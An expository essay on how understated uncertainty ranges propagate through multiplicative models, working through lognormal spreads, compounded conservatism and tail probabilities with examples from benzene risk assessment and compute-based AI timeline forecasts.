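# How understated input ranges narrow the output of multiplicative models, with examples from compute-based AI forecasts

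## Uncertain factors, intervals and calibration

A multiplicative model estimates a quantity by multiplying or dividing several others, called factors. Risk assessors and engineers use such models when they can't measure a quantity directly but know something about its factors, and several forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) since 2020 also use them. Because the factors are uncertain, the analyst enters a range for each, and the model returns a range for the result.

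*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) estimates how much benzene in soil raises a child's lifetime risk of cancer. The estimate depends mainly on three uncertain quantities: the concentration of benzene in the soil (about 0.65 to 8.2 milligrams per kilogram), the amount of soil a child swallows in a day (about 8 to 116 milligrams), and the potency of benzene as a carcinogen (a ninefold range). The model multiplies them and adjusts for body weight and days of exposure. If each range is somewhat too narrow, because the people who estimated it knew less than they thought, the resulting range for the risk is less trustworthy but looks no different from a sound one.

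### From an interval to a log spread

The ranges just given are 90% intervals, which run from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Whoever states one is claiming a 90% chance that the true value lies inside it, a 5% chance that it lies below and a 5% chance that it lies above. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. A person whose 90% intervals have 90% coverage is calibrated.

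A single 90% interval cannot show whether an expert is calibrated, because a calibrated expert still expects to miss one time in ten. Checking calibration requires a batch of questions with known answers. In the expert panels that Cooke (2025) describes in *Wisdom or Madness*, each expert answers about 14 such questions from their own field, on average, and a calibrated expert should miss one or two. Cooke's test also depends on where the true values fall. About 45% should be between the 5th percentile and the median, and another 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, so an expert who always guesses low can fail even if every answer falls within their intervals.

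Factors that multiply are easier to handle as logarithms, which turn products into sums and equal ratios into equal distances. On a base-10 scale, one unit is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM). The distances from 1 to 1,000 and from 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ are both three OOM. The natural logarithm (ln) uses smaller units, about 2.3 per OOM.

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Shlyakhter's three factors are all lognormal, and the shape suits quantities that cannot be negative and that people know to within a factor of two or ten, say, rather than to within plus or minus five. Two numbers describe how uncertain a lognormal quantity is, and either can be worked out from the other:

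- The fold range, r, is the 95th percentile divided by the 5th.
- The log spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the quantity's logarithm.

The conversion takes one step. In a normal distribution the 5th and 95th percentiles lie 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, which makes 3.29 standard deviations from end to end. On the logarithmic scale the distance from end to end is ln r. Hence

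σ = ln r / 3.29

A 90% interval whose top is ten times its bottom has r = 10 and ln r = 2.30, so σ is about 0.70, or 0.30 in OOM. Moving up by one σ multiplies the quantity by e^0.70, or about 2. Someone who gives this interval is therefore claiming to be about two-thirds confident that the true value is within a factor of two of the median.

The divisor 3.29 applies to 90% intervals of a normal distribution. For an 80% interval the divisor is 2.56, and for a 68% interval it is 2. Many published ranges come with no percentage, so the analyst has to choose one. Shlyakhter treated old energy and population projections that gave only a low, a reference and a high figure as 68% intervals. This was a charitable choice, since any higher percentage would have made the forecasters look worse. The formula also assumes that the median is midway between the ends on the logarithmic scale. An interval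 from 1 to 100 with a best guess of 10 meets this assumption, but if the best guess is 50, a single σ will misdescribe the range. Shlyakhter fitted the two sides of such lopsided ranges separately.

To get a range for the product, analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the values and records the result, typically thousands of times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results are the ends of the output's 90% interval. If three factors are independent, multiplying their 95th percentiles together would make the upper end too high, because the chance that all three exceed those values at once is only 1 in 8,000. If the input ranges are too narrow, the simulated interval will be too narrow as well, and more draws will only reduce its sampling noise.

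### How often stated intervals hold the truth

People's intervals for uncertain quantities usually contain the true value much less often than they should. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, by Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author, gives the standard finding that 90% intervals contain the true value 40 to 60% of the time. The classic figure from business comes from *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2010), which collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from executives and found that their 80% intervals contained the actual return 36% of the time. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 6,864 assessments by 530 experts in 49 studies. Too many true values fell in the tails of the experts' distributions, and only 27% of the experts passed the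 standard test of accuracy at the 5% level.

We can use these coverage figures to estimate how much too narrow the intervals are. The understatement ratio, k, is the stated log spread divided by the actual log spread of the errors, so a k of 1 is correct and anything below 1 is too narrow. If the errors are normal on the logarithmic scale and the intervals are centred properly, a k of 0.8 lowers the coverage of 90% intervals to 81%. Coverage of 60% corresponds to a k of about 0.5, and coverage of 40% to about 0.3. Under these assumptions, the typical interval in the experiments is between a third and a half as wide as it should be on that scale.

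The proviso about centring matters because an interval can miss by being in the wrong place. For the executives, the problem does seem to be width. *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, by Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, found that chief financial officers' forecasts of returns were right on average but their intervals were far too narrow. The officers widened their intervals after a miss, but not by enough. AI forecasts have also had the centre wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks, while specialists in the field gave 24.6%. Low coverage alone does not show whether an interval is too narrow or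 misplaced, so a k calculated from it mixes the two errors.

Errors don't always follow the distribution that a single k implies. Shlyakhter compared old measurements in nuclear and particle physics with later, much more precise ones. The later value lay more than two stated standard deviations away in 15 to 30% of cases, compared with 5% under a normal distribution. About 5% lay more than four away, compared with less than 0.01% under a normal distribution. He suggested that stated uncertainties are usually wrong by a little but occasionally by a lot, and that these occasional cases make extreme errors more common. The population and energy projections had even longer tails. A k that fits the middle of the distribution may therefore still make extreme errors look much rarer than they are.

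Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) reports that economic forecasters gave ranges that were too wide for periods of less than a year, but significantly too narrow for periods of one to two years. Forecasts of advanced AI mostly look further ahead than that. There is also an argument over what the experiments measure. Mandelkern and his co-author think that people may narrow their intervals to make them more informative, trading away some accuracy. For example, "between 1 million and 1 billion" is a correct but useless answer for the population of the United Kingdom. This may justify the narrow intervals, but it doesn't make them suitable inputs for a model, because the simulation treats any range entered as a 90% interval as a 90% interval, whatever the person meant by it.

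Asking a language model for the ranges does not appear to solve the problem. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on rough numerical estimates, and the models' 99% intervals contained the true answer 65% of the time.

There is little direct evidence on how often people's intervals contain the true value for long-range questions about AI. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, analysed readers' 90% intervals for questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, but nobody can grade those yet. The argument that input ranges in AI forecasting models are too narrow therefore rests largely on how people's intervals perform on other kinds of questions.

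### Dating advanced AI from computing power

A compute-based timeline model estimates when developers will be able to afford the computation that some advanced AI system needs. It starts with the training-compute requirement, which is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, needed to train a system of the specified ability. It then projects how much computation a developer could put into a single training run in each future year. The best-known model of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report lists three trends behind the projection: better algorithms, cheaper computing and a greater willingness to spend. Cheaper computing and bigger budgets raise the physical compute in a run. Better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that gain in efficiency. The forecast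 date is the year in which effective compute reaches the requirement. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* defines the same point in terms of money, as when the amount AI labs can spend equals the cost of the training.

With steady growth, the arithmetic fits on one line:

years to wait = gap in OOM / growth in OOM per year

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the requirement is 6 OOM above today's effective compute and that effective compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year. The wait is then 12 years. If the requirement is ten times larger, the gap becomes 7 OOM and the wait 14 years. If growth is only 0.4 OOM a year, the original 6 OOM take 15 years. At a given growth rate, a tenfold error in the requirement changes the wait by the same number of years whatever the size of the gap. An error in the growth rate changes the wait proportionally, so its effect in years is greater when the gap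 is larger.

All these inputs are uncertain, and the requirement is usually a product of other poorly known quantities, including the computing power of the human brain. Karnofsky thinks the biological anchors method is the best one available, but that its many assumptions and uncertain estimates make it less reliable. People often also have the more specific worry that if each input range is slightly too narrow, multiplying the inputs makes the output range much too narrow. If every stated log spread were 80% of what it should be, and the shortfalls multiplied as the factors do, ten factors would leave the output with 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its proper spread. Such a forecast would be of very little use, even if each input looked careful.

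Shlyakhter raises a similar concern when he writes that the usual 95% bounds on such quantities are "very sensitive to the underestimation of the true uncertainty". In his benzene example, the stated spreads imply a 95th percentile for the risk of roughly 1.4 in a billion. When he allowed for unsuspected errors as large as those he had found in physics, which make the true spread about 1.8 times the stated one on average, the figure a regulator would look at rose sixfold, to nearly 9 in a billion. He widened the uncertainty of the whole product at once rather than factor by factor, so his calculation shows how strongly an upper bound responds to the spread, but not whether the understatement grows with the number of factors. That depends on how the factors' spreads combine. If the factors are independent, their variances add on a log scale.

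## How spreads combine when factors are multiplied

The variances add because logarithms turn a product into a sum. If Y = X₁ × X₂, then

ln Y = ln X₁ + ln X₂

Let d₁ and d₂ be the errors in the two logarithms, meaning how far each true value lies from the average of its distribution. The error in ln Y is d₁ + d₂, and its square is

(d₁ + d₂)² = d₁² + d₂² + 2d₁d₂

The variance is the average squared error, so the first two terms average σ₁² and σ₂². The last term depends on whether the factors are independent, which means that knowing the error in one gives no clue to the error in the other. If they are, positive and negative values of d₁d₂ cancel and the term averages zero. (If the two errors tend to go the same way, it is positive and the product is more uncertain.) For any number of independent factors, the log spread of the product, σ_Y, therefore follows from

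σ_Y² = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_n²

This does not require the factors to be lognormal. If they are, the product is exactly lognormal too, because a sum of independent normal quantities is normal. Each σ is then ln r / 3.29, the 3.29 cancels from both sides, and the fold range of the product is

R = exp(√[(ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + … + (ln r_n)²])

The divisor cancels, so the formula also works for 80% or 68% intervals, as long as all the inputs use the same percentage. The output interval then has that percentage too.

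In *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, Slob (1994) offered an analytical treatment of this kind as a quick alternative to Monte Carlo simulation. Multiplicative models with lognormal uncertainties are very common in risk assessment, and Slob pointed out that their uncertainty can be calculated with a desk calculator.

Shlyakhter's benzene estimate makes a convenient example. Its three main factors contribute as follows:

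- The concentration in the soil has an r of 12.6, so ln r is 2.53 and its square is 6.4.
- The soil swallowed has an r of 14.5, so ln r is 2.67 and its square is 7.2.
- The potency has an r of 9, so ln r is 2.20 and its square is 4.8.

The squares sum to 18.4, whose square root is 4.29, and e^4.29 is about 73. If the factors are independent, the top of the 90% interval for the risk is about 73 times the bottom. The median risk is the product of the three medians, adjusted for body weight and days of exposure. If those adjustments are known exactly, they move the interval up or down without changing that ratio.

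Engineers often describe such a range by its error factor, which is the square root of r. Britton, Al Hassan and Ring use it in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a guide for aerospace analysts. For the benzene risk, the error factor is about 8.5, so the 95th percentile is about 8.5 times the median and the 5th percentile is the median divided by about 8.5.

When all n factors have the same fold range, the formula shrinks to

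R = r^√n

On a logarithmic scale, the width of the output grows with the square root of the number of factors. Suppose a model has nine factors with independent errors, and one σ for each is a factor of 2. One σ for the product is then a factor of 2³, or 8. If all nine factors were off by one σ in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of 2⁹, or 512, but when errors are independent, some overestimates offset some underestimates.

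### Stacking the low ends and the high ends

If three independent lognormal factors each have an r of 100, their product has a fold range of 100^√3, or about 2,900. Multiplying all the low ends to get the bottom of the output range and all the high ends to get the top gives 100³, or a million, which overstates the fold range by a factor of more than 300.

Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together makes the output range too wide, while understated input ranges make it too narrow, so the two errors can offset each other and go unnoticed. With four independent, equally uncertain factors, the first error doubles the width of the output range on the log scale, which exactly offsets input ranges that are half as wide as they should be.

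Risk assessors call the upper half of the problem compounded conservatism. A risk estimate is conservative if it is more likely to be too high than too low, and an assessor who enters a cautious value for every factor gets a result far more cautious than any of them. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared two measures of the effect. The first is the percentile of the output distribution reached by the stacked value, which is the product of the cautious values. The second, F, is the stacked value divided by the output's value at the percentile the assessor wanted. The table applies both measures to independent lognormal factors that each have an r of 10.

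| Number of factors | Correct fold range of the product | Fold range from stacked ends | Percentile reached by stacking the 95th percentiles | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 100 | 99.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 54 | 1,000 | 99.8 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 170 | 100,000 | 99.99 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,450 | 10 billion | 99.99999 | 2,600 |

For three factors, the chance that the product exceeds the stacked value is about 1 in 460. This is much higher than the 1 in 8,000 chance that all three factors exceed their 95th percentiles at once, because a very high value of one factor can make up for less extreme values of the other two. It is still far below the 1 in 20 chance that the assessor intended.

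The two measures can give quite different impressions. When the factors are equally uncertain, the percentile depends only on how many there are, while F also depends on how uncertain they are. Ten factors with an r of only 1.2 put the stacked value at the 99.99999th percentile, but F is less than 2, which may be too small to matter. Cullen also worked through five simulations from the literature and found that conservatism compounded dramatically in some cases and much less in others.

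*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* attributes the size of the effect to the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile the assessor chooses. For lognormal factors all three appear in one formula. If z is the number of standard deviations between the median and the chosen percentile (1.645 for the 95th), the stacked value lies z′ standard deviations above the median of the product, where

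z′ = z × (σ₁ + … + σ_n) / √(σ₁² + … + σ_n²)

Stacking medians gives the median of the product (z′ = 0). Stacking the 75th percentiles of three equally uncertain factors gives the 88th percentile of the product. If one factor has a log spread of 2 and the other two have 0.1 each, stacking the 95th percentiles gives only about the 96th, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first factor.

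These calculations mattered for Superfund, the US federal programme for cleaning up the worst contaminated sites. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had decided that no more than 5 to 10% of the exposed population should face a risk above its goal, which amounts to aiming at the 90th to 95th percentile. According to *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, the methods and exposure values in the agency's guidance overshot this aim because they combined several conservative assumptions. To hit the 95th percentile of a product of three equally uncertain lognormal factors, an assessor would enter each at about its 83rd percentile, or about its 70th if there were ten factors.

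The same problem occurs in nuclear safety. *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses* (Jamali, 2015) calculates the risk from an accident at a fictitious facility and finds large differences between the 95th percentile and the value with every input at its upper bound. Jamali thinks how quickly the two diverge is "often beyond the expert analysts' intuitive feeling". This may be because, as the table shows, going from three factors to ten raises F from about 4 to 2,600.

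Some risk analysts have disputed the complaint about compounding. Finkel, in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), argued that a series of truly conservative steps can still produce a reasonable estimate, and that caution at some stages may make up for omitting others. Finkel conceded that conservatism makes estimates hard to compare. A regulator might unknowingly compare an estimate that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low with one that has a 1 in 10 chance, and spend money on the wrong risk.

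The mathematical version of the objection is that extra uncertainty raises the mean of a lognormal quantity even if the median stays the same, because the mean is the median times exp(σ²/2). In an example from Britton and colleagues, a component with a median failure rate of 50 per million hours has a mean rate of about 62 if the error factor is 3, and 122 if it is 9. *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, a National Academies appendix that one committee member wrote to represent the view of several, compares the mean with the 95th percentile. The two almost coincide when one standard deviation is a factor of 25 either way, and with still more uncertainty the mean is higher. Since the means of independent factors multiply, multiplying the 95th percentiles of several factors this uncertain gives a result below the mean of their product, and each additional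 factor increases the shortfall.

This is correct, but only for very uncertain factors. The 95th percentile of a lognormal quantity falls below its mean only when r exceeds about 50,000. The benzene factors have an r of 9 to 15, and stacking their 95th percentiles gives a risk about 17 times the mean. The argument also concerns choosing a single cautious number for a regulator, so even where it holds, it does not show that stacked ends form a 90% interval.

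Stacking the ends is legitimate when an analyst is unwilling to assume independence. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* describes a method called probability bounds analysis, in which the analyst takes the full range of outputs that the input ranges allow and calculates an approximate probability for it from the probabilities of the inputs. With three 90% intervals, the chance that at least one misses is at most 30%, however the errors are related, so the stacked range has at least a 70% chance of containing the true product. If the three factors are independent, lognormal and equally uncertain, that chance is 99.6%. An analyst who doesn't assume independence may therefore report a range that is far too wide for its stated probability.

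### Why the widest factor dominates

Because the rule adds squares, a factor with four times the log spread of another contributes sixteen times the variance. The variance share of a factor is its part of the total:

variance share of factor i = σᵢ² / σ_Y²

If three factors have log spreads of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, their variances are 4, 0.25 and 0.25, which sum to 4.5, so σ_Y is 2.12. The widest factor accounts for 89% of the total variance, and the others account for less than 6% each.

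Suppose a research team has the money to halve one of these spreads. Halving one of the small ones lowers the total variance to 4.31 and σ_Y by 2%, to 2.08, which narrows the fold range of the 90% interval from about 1,070 to 930. Halving the large one lowers the variance to 1.5 and σ_Y by 42%, to 1.22, which narrows the fold range to about 56. Even perfect knowledge of both small factors would leave the fold range at about 720.

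The variance share can be used to estimate the effect of a small change in a factor's spread. If an analyst widens one factor's log spread by 10%, the output's log spread grows by roughly 10% times that factor's share. In this example, that is about 9% for the widest factor and about half a percent for either of the others. An analyst worried about narrow ranges should therefore look first at the widest factor, although it may already look the most cautious. The exception is a factor with a small stated spread that is much too narrow. Correcting a stated log spread of 0.5 to 2 would raise σ_Y from 2.12 to 2.87, and an analyst could not detect this error from the stated variance shares.

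In the benzene estimate the shares are 39% for the soil swallowed, 35% for the concentration and 26% for the potency, so no single measurement would remove most of the spread. Rai and Krewski (1998), in *Uncertainty and Variability Analysis in Multiplicative Risk Models*, developed analytical methods for finding such contributions, which they considered cumbersome to get from Monte Carlo runs, and applied them to the cancer risk from radon in drinking water. Their framework also separates uncertainty, which is ignorance of the right value, from variability, which is real difference between people. More research might narrow the range for the potency of radon, but it won't reduce the differences in how much water people drink.

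### Dividing by a factor or raising it to a power

Dividing by an uncertain factor adds just as much uncertainty as multiplying by it. The logarithm of X / Z is ln X − ln Z, and the minus sign disappears when the errors are squared, so for independent factors

σ_Y² = σ_X² + σ_Z²

Suppose that a budget of 1 to 10 million dollars buys computing time at 1 to 10 dollars an hour. Dividing the low budget by the low price gives a million hours, as does dividing the high budget by the high price, as if there were no uncertainty. Dividing the low budget by the high price and the high budget by the low price gives 100,000 to 10 million hours, which repeats the stacking error. The correct fold range is 10^√2, or about 26, so the 90% interval runs from about 200,000 to 5.1 million hours.

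The waiting time in a compute-based timeline model is also a quotient, the gap in OOM divided by the growth in OOM per year. Although the gap is already a difference of logarithms, it can be treated here as a positive number with a range. If the 90% intervals were 3 to 12 OOM for the gap and 0.25 to 1 OOM a year for the growth (made-up figures), each would have an r of 4 and the median wait would be 12 years. The fold range of the wait would be 4^√2, or about 7, giving an interval of roughly 4.5 to 32 years. Dividing the smallest gap by the fastest growth and the largest gap by the slowest growth would instead give 3 to 48 years.

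Raising a factor X to the power a multiplies its log spread by |a|, because ln(X^a) = a × ln X. The log spread becomes |a|σ and the fold range becomes r^|a|. For example, if the radius of a sphere has a fold range of 2, its volume has a fold range of 8. Squaring a factor with a fold range of 10 gives a fold range of 100, whereas multiplying two independent factors with that range gives only about 26. The square has the wider range because the same error enters twice, while independent errors can partly cancel.

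Growth over several years works the same way. If computing power grows by the same uncertain factor each year, between 2 and 3, then after ten years it has grown by a factor of between 1,024 and 59,049. A fold range of 1.5 in the yearly factor becomes a fold range of about 58 over the decade.

For a model that combines all these operations, Y = X₁^a₁ × X₂^a₂ × …, the rule is

σ_Y² = a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂² + …

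with a negative power for anything in the denominator. The analyst has to simplify the model first, so that each factor appears only once. If the same uncertain price is in both the numerator and the denominator it cancels, and adding its variance twice would create uncertainty that isn't there. The rule also doesn't cover sums. A model that adds two uncertain costs before multiplying by something else needs a simulation, or at least a separate estimate of the log spread of the total.

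### Inputs that are not lognormal

Analysts often enter a range as two hard limits instead of as percentiles of a bell curve. A log-uniform distribution makes equal ratios between the limits equally likely. If the limits are 1 and 100, a value is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and the median is 10. A uniform distribution makes equal differences equally likely, so with the same limits a value has about a 9% chance of falling between 1 and 10, and the median is about 50.

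Variances still add in both cases, but the distribution's shape affects how a stated range converts to a log spread. For a log-uniform factor, σ is ln(high limit / low limit) / 3.46. If the analyst gives the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of the limits, the divisor is 3.12. Both divisors are close to the lognormal figure of 3.29. The table shows how each reading of "1 to 100" affects a product of three independent factors.

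| How the analyst enters "1 to 100" | Log spread of each factor | Fold range of the product (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, 5th and 95th percentiles | 1.40 | 2,900 |
| Log-uniform, 5th and 95th percentiles | 1.48 | 4,900 |
| Log-uniform, hard limits | 1.33 | 2,100 |
| Uniform, hard limits | 0.89 | 140 |

The first three results differ by a factor of about two, which is small compared with the million that stacking would give. The uniform distribution is the outlier. Its log spread can never exceed 1, however close to zero the lower limit is, because most of the probability stays near the upper limit. An analyst who is unsure of a quantity across several orders of magnitude therefore narrows the input a great deal by entering a uniform distribution, even if both ends of the range stay the same.

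This may help explain why the literature disagrees about whether the shape matters. Jamali found the nuclear results insensitive to the underlying distributions. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, by contrast, cites hypothetical case studies by Carlson-Lynch and colleagues in which the choice of distribution changed both the numbers and their interpretation. Both results are possible because changing the shape makes little difference to the width if the log spread stays about the same, but it can easily change the log spread too.

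*Charged-Particle Thermonuclear Reaction Rates* (2010), on nuclear reactions, notes that when σ is 0.1 or less, a lognormal curve and a normal curve with the same mean and variance look identical on a plot. For uncertainties this small, the log spread is practically the same as the percentage error, so log spreads combine by the rule that science students learn for measurement errors. Multiplying two factors with independent errors of 10% gives a product with an error of about 14%.

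The shape of each factor's distribution matters less as the number of factors grows. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent contributions tends towards a normal distribution under fairly broad conditions, whatever the shapes of the contributions. The University of Texas' *Lognormal Distribution* applies the theorem to products by taking logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. The product therefore tends towards a lognormal distribution. One of the paper's examples is the concentration of a pollutant after successive dilutions, each of which multiplies the concentration by some fraction.

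A product can come close to a lognormal with only a few factors. The 90% interval of a single log-uniform factor is 3.12 log spreads wide. For a product of equally wide log-uniform factors, it is 3.35 with two factors, 3.32 with three and 3.30 with four, compared with 3.29 for a lognormal. *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition* (2015) simulated the product of two factors and found its density close to a lognormal, though not identical. Part of the lognormal's appeal in that paper was that multiplying lognormal factors gives another lognormal. The main alternative considered, a gamma distribution for the logarithms, stays in the same family only if every factor has the same scale parameter.

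The theorem is less useful when one factor dominates. If the widest factor has 89% of the variance, the output's distribution will have mostly the same shape as that factor's, even with nine more factors whose spreads are tiny. Convergence is also slowest in the tails. For example, a product of ten log-uniform factors cannot exceed the product of their upper limits, whereas the lognormal that approximates it has no maximum.

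## What equal understatement does as factors are added

Suppose an analyst multiplies n independent lognormal factors. The stated medians have no systematic bias, but every stated log spread is too small by the same understatement ratio, k. If the true log spread of factor i is σᵢ, the analyst enters kσᵢ. Because variances add, the model's log spread for the product, s_Y, follows from

s_Y² = (kσ₁)² + (kσ₂)² + … + (kσ_n)² = k² × (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_n²) = k²σ_Y²

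Taking the square root gives s_Y = kσ_Y. The output's log spread is k times what it should be, however many factors the model has. The factors don't have to be equally uncertain, as long as k is the same for all of them.

Independent spreads combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle, with the output's spread as the long side. If the short sides are 3 and 4, the long side is 5. If both short sides shrink by 30%, to 2.1 and 2.8, the long side also shrinks by 30%, to 3.5.

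In the earlier example of ten factors, each with 80% of its proper log spread, the output therefore keeps 80% and not 11%.

Coverage follows directly. The stated 90% interval reaches 1.645 stated log spreads either side of the median, which is only 1.645k true ones. If Φ(z) is the probability that a normal quantity lies less than z standard deviations above its mean, then

coverage = 2Φ(1.645k) − 1

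Coverage is about 75% at k = 0.7 and 59% at k = 0.5. The formula does not contain n, the number of factors, so the output interval has the same coverage as the input intervals. Adding factors does not compound the understatement as measured by log spread or coverage.

The same is true of every other percentile. *Reliability of Expert Judgements* (Begg, 2013) describes a model of an oil field investment in which engineers are overconfident about inputs such as the field's area. At one setting, the value they call the 10th percentile is really the 20th, which corresponds to a k of 0.66. If every factor in a product is understated by this much, the product's stated 10th percentile is also really the 20th, and its 80% interval, like those of the inputs, contains the true value 60% of the time.

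The chance that every input interval contains its true value does fall quickly as factors are added, which may be partly why people expect the output to get worse. With ten 90% intervals, that chance is 35% if the intervals are calibrated and 6% at k = 0.7. But the output's interval can contain the true product even if several inputs miss, because an overestimate of one factor can offset an underestimate of another.

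### How realistic these values of k are

Recent tests of language models give values of k in about this range. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions whose answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search a collection of earlier news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, at 79.1%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. If the intervals were centred properly, these coverage rates imply k values of 0.76, 0.70 and 0.53. Centring was probably imperfect, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide intervals and still reached only 68%.

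*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports on 93 experts who gave 75% intervals for four outcomes. On average, 1.82 of the four outcomes (about 46%) fell inside an expert's intervals, which implies a k of roughly 0.5. For the 1,459 non-experts, the average was 0.49 outcomes, and k would be below 0.2. Four outcomes of a single pandemic are a small sample, and a forecaster who underestimated one probably underestimated the others, so the low coverage may be due more to where people placed their intervals than to how narrow they made them.

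Using a single k for every factor is a simplification. In QuantSightBench, most models had more than 80% coverage when the answer was between 1 and 10 but less than 65% when it was above 100,000. A forecast that multiplies a small ratio by a very large count might well have a lower k for the count.

The other simplification is that the factors are lognormal. The coverage result depends on this assumption, though the log-spread result does not. If the factors are instead log-uniform and k is 0.7, a single factor's 90% interval has 63% coverage. Coverage rises to 73% for the product of two equally wide factors and approaches the lognormal figure of 75% as more are added, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the second factor.

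### The shortfall in the fold range

A constant proportion on the log scale is not a constant proportion on the ordinary scale. Let r be the true fold range of each of n equally uncertain factors. The true fold range of the product is r^√n, but the model gives r^(k√n). The first is larger than the second by a factor of

r^((1−k)√n)

In the table, each factor has a true fold range of 10 and k is 0.7, so the analyst enters a fold range of 5 for each.

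| Number of factors | Coverage of the output's 90% interval | Stated fold range | True fold range | True fold range / stated | True mean / stated mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 5 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 75% | 25 | 100 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 75% | 126 | 1,000 | 8 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 75% | 631 | 10,000 | 16 | 7.4 |

In every row, the stated interval is 30% shorter than it should be on the log scale. For one factor, the missing length is 0.3 OOM, or a factor of 2. For sixteen factors, the correct interval is four times as long, so the missing length is 1.2 OOM, or a factor of 16. If the shortfalls multiplied, sixteen factors of 2 would instead make 65,536. Half of the missing length is at each end, so with sixteen factors the stated 95th percentile is too low by a factor of 4 and the stated 5th percentile is too high by the same factor.

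The shortfall depends on the total spread, not on the number of factors as such. If R is the true fold range of the output, the shortfall is R^(1−k). A single factor with a true fold range of 1,000 therefore has the same shortfall as nine factors with true fold ranges of 10 each. Splitting one factor into several does not change the shortfall if the parts together are as wide as the original and have the same k, and adding a factor that is known almost exactly barely changes it.

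The stated fold range for the benzene risk is about 73. If k were 0.7 for all three factors, the true fold range would be about 460.

*Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition* addresses how precise the inputs must be for the result to be usable. In a sum of ten similar normal contributions, each has to be about three times more certain than the total. For products, the paper recommends input bands narrower than the band required of the result. This is sound if the analyst narrows the bands by collecting better data. If the analyst only states narrower ranges to hit the target, k will fall and the output will look precise enough when it isn't.

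### The understated mean

The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median times exp(σ²/2), so an analyst who understates the spread also understates the mean, even with the right median. For n factors with the same true log spread σ, the true mean of the product exceeds the stated one by a factor of

exp(½ × (1 − k²) × nσ²)

The shortfall in the mean compounds because the means of independent factors multiply. In the table, understating one factor's range divides the mean by about 1.13, and understating all sixteen divides it by 1.13¹⁶, or about 7.4 using the unrounded value. At k = 0.5, the mean is divided by 1.20 for one factor and by 19 for sixteen.

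The mean is so sensitive because a few very high outcomes account for most of it. With sixteen factors, the top 5% of outcomes make up 88% of the true mean, and an understated spread makes these outcomes too rare. The formula may exaggerate the error for quantities with a ceiling, such as lifetime cancer risk, which cannot exceed 1.

This matters if the forecast is used to estimate a mean, but not if only the median is needed. The expected number of cancers in a population, for example, is the mean risk multiplied by the number of people exposed. For benzene, the true mean would be 2.4 times the stated one if k were 0.7, and 12 times if k were 0.5. Adding up many such estimates doesn't remove the error, because the mean of a total is the sum of the means and every term is too low.

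Some analysts estimate the means of their inputs rather than the medians. According to *Propagation of Uncertainty*, many risk analyses give only mean values for their results, and often for their inputs too. If the input means are right, the product's mean is right whatever the spreads are, but the model's median is too high by the factor in the last column of the table. The interval is then centred too high as well as too narrow, and its coverage falls as factors are added. At k = 0.7 it drops from 74% with one factor to 64% with sixteen. The rule that coverage doesn't depend on n therefore holds when the input medians are right, but not when only the means are.

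### Tail probabilities

Understated input ranges distort the probabilities of extreme outcomes much more than they distort coverage. If an outcome is z stated log spreads above the model's median, it is only kz true log spreads above it, so the real probability of an outcome at least that high is 1 − Φ(kz).

| Stated chance of exceeding a value | Real chance if k = 0.7 | Real chance if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
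| 10% | 18% | 26% |
| 5% | 12% | 21% |
| 1% | 5% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 3% |

The first row is wrong by a factor of two or three, and the last by a factor of about 50 or 300. These figures hold however many inputs are multiplied, because k is the same for the output as for the inputs.

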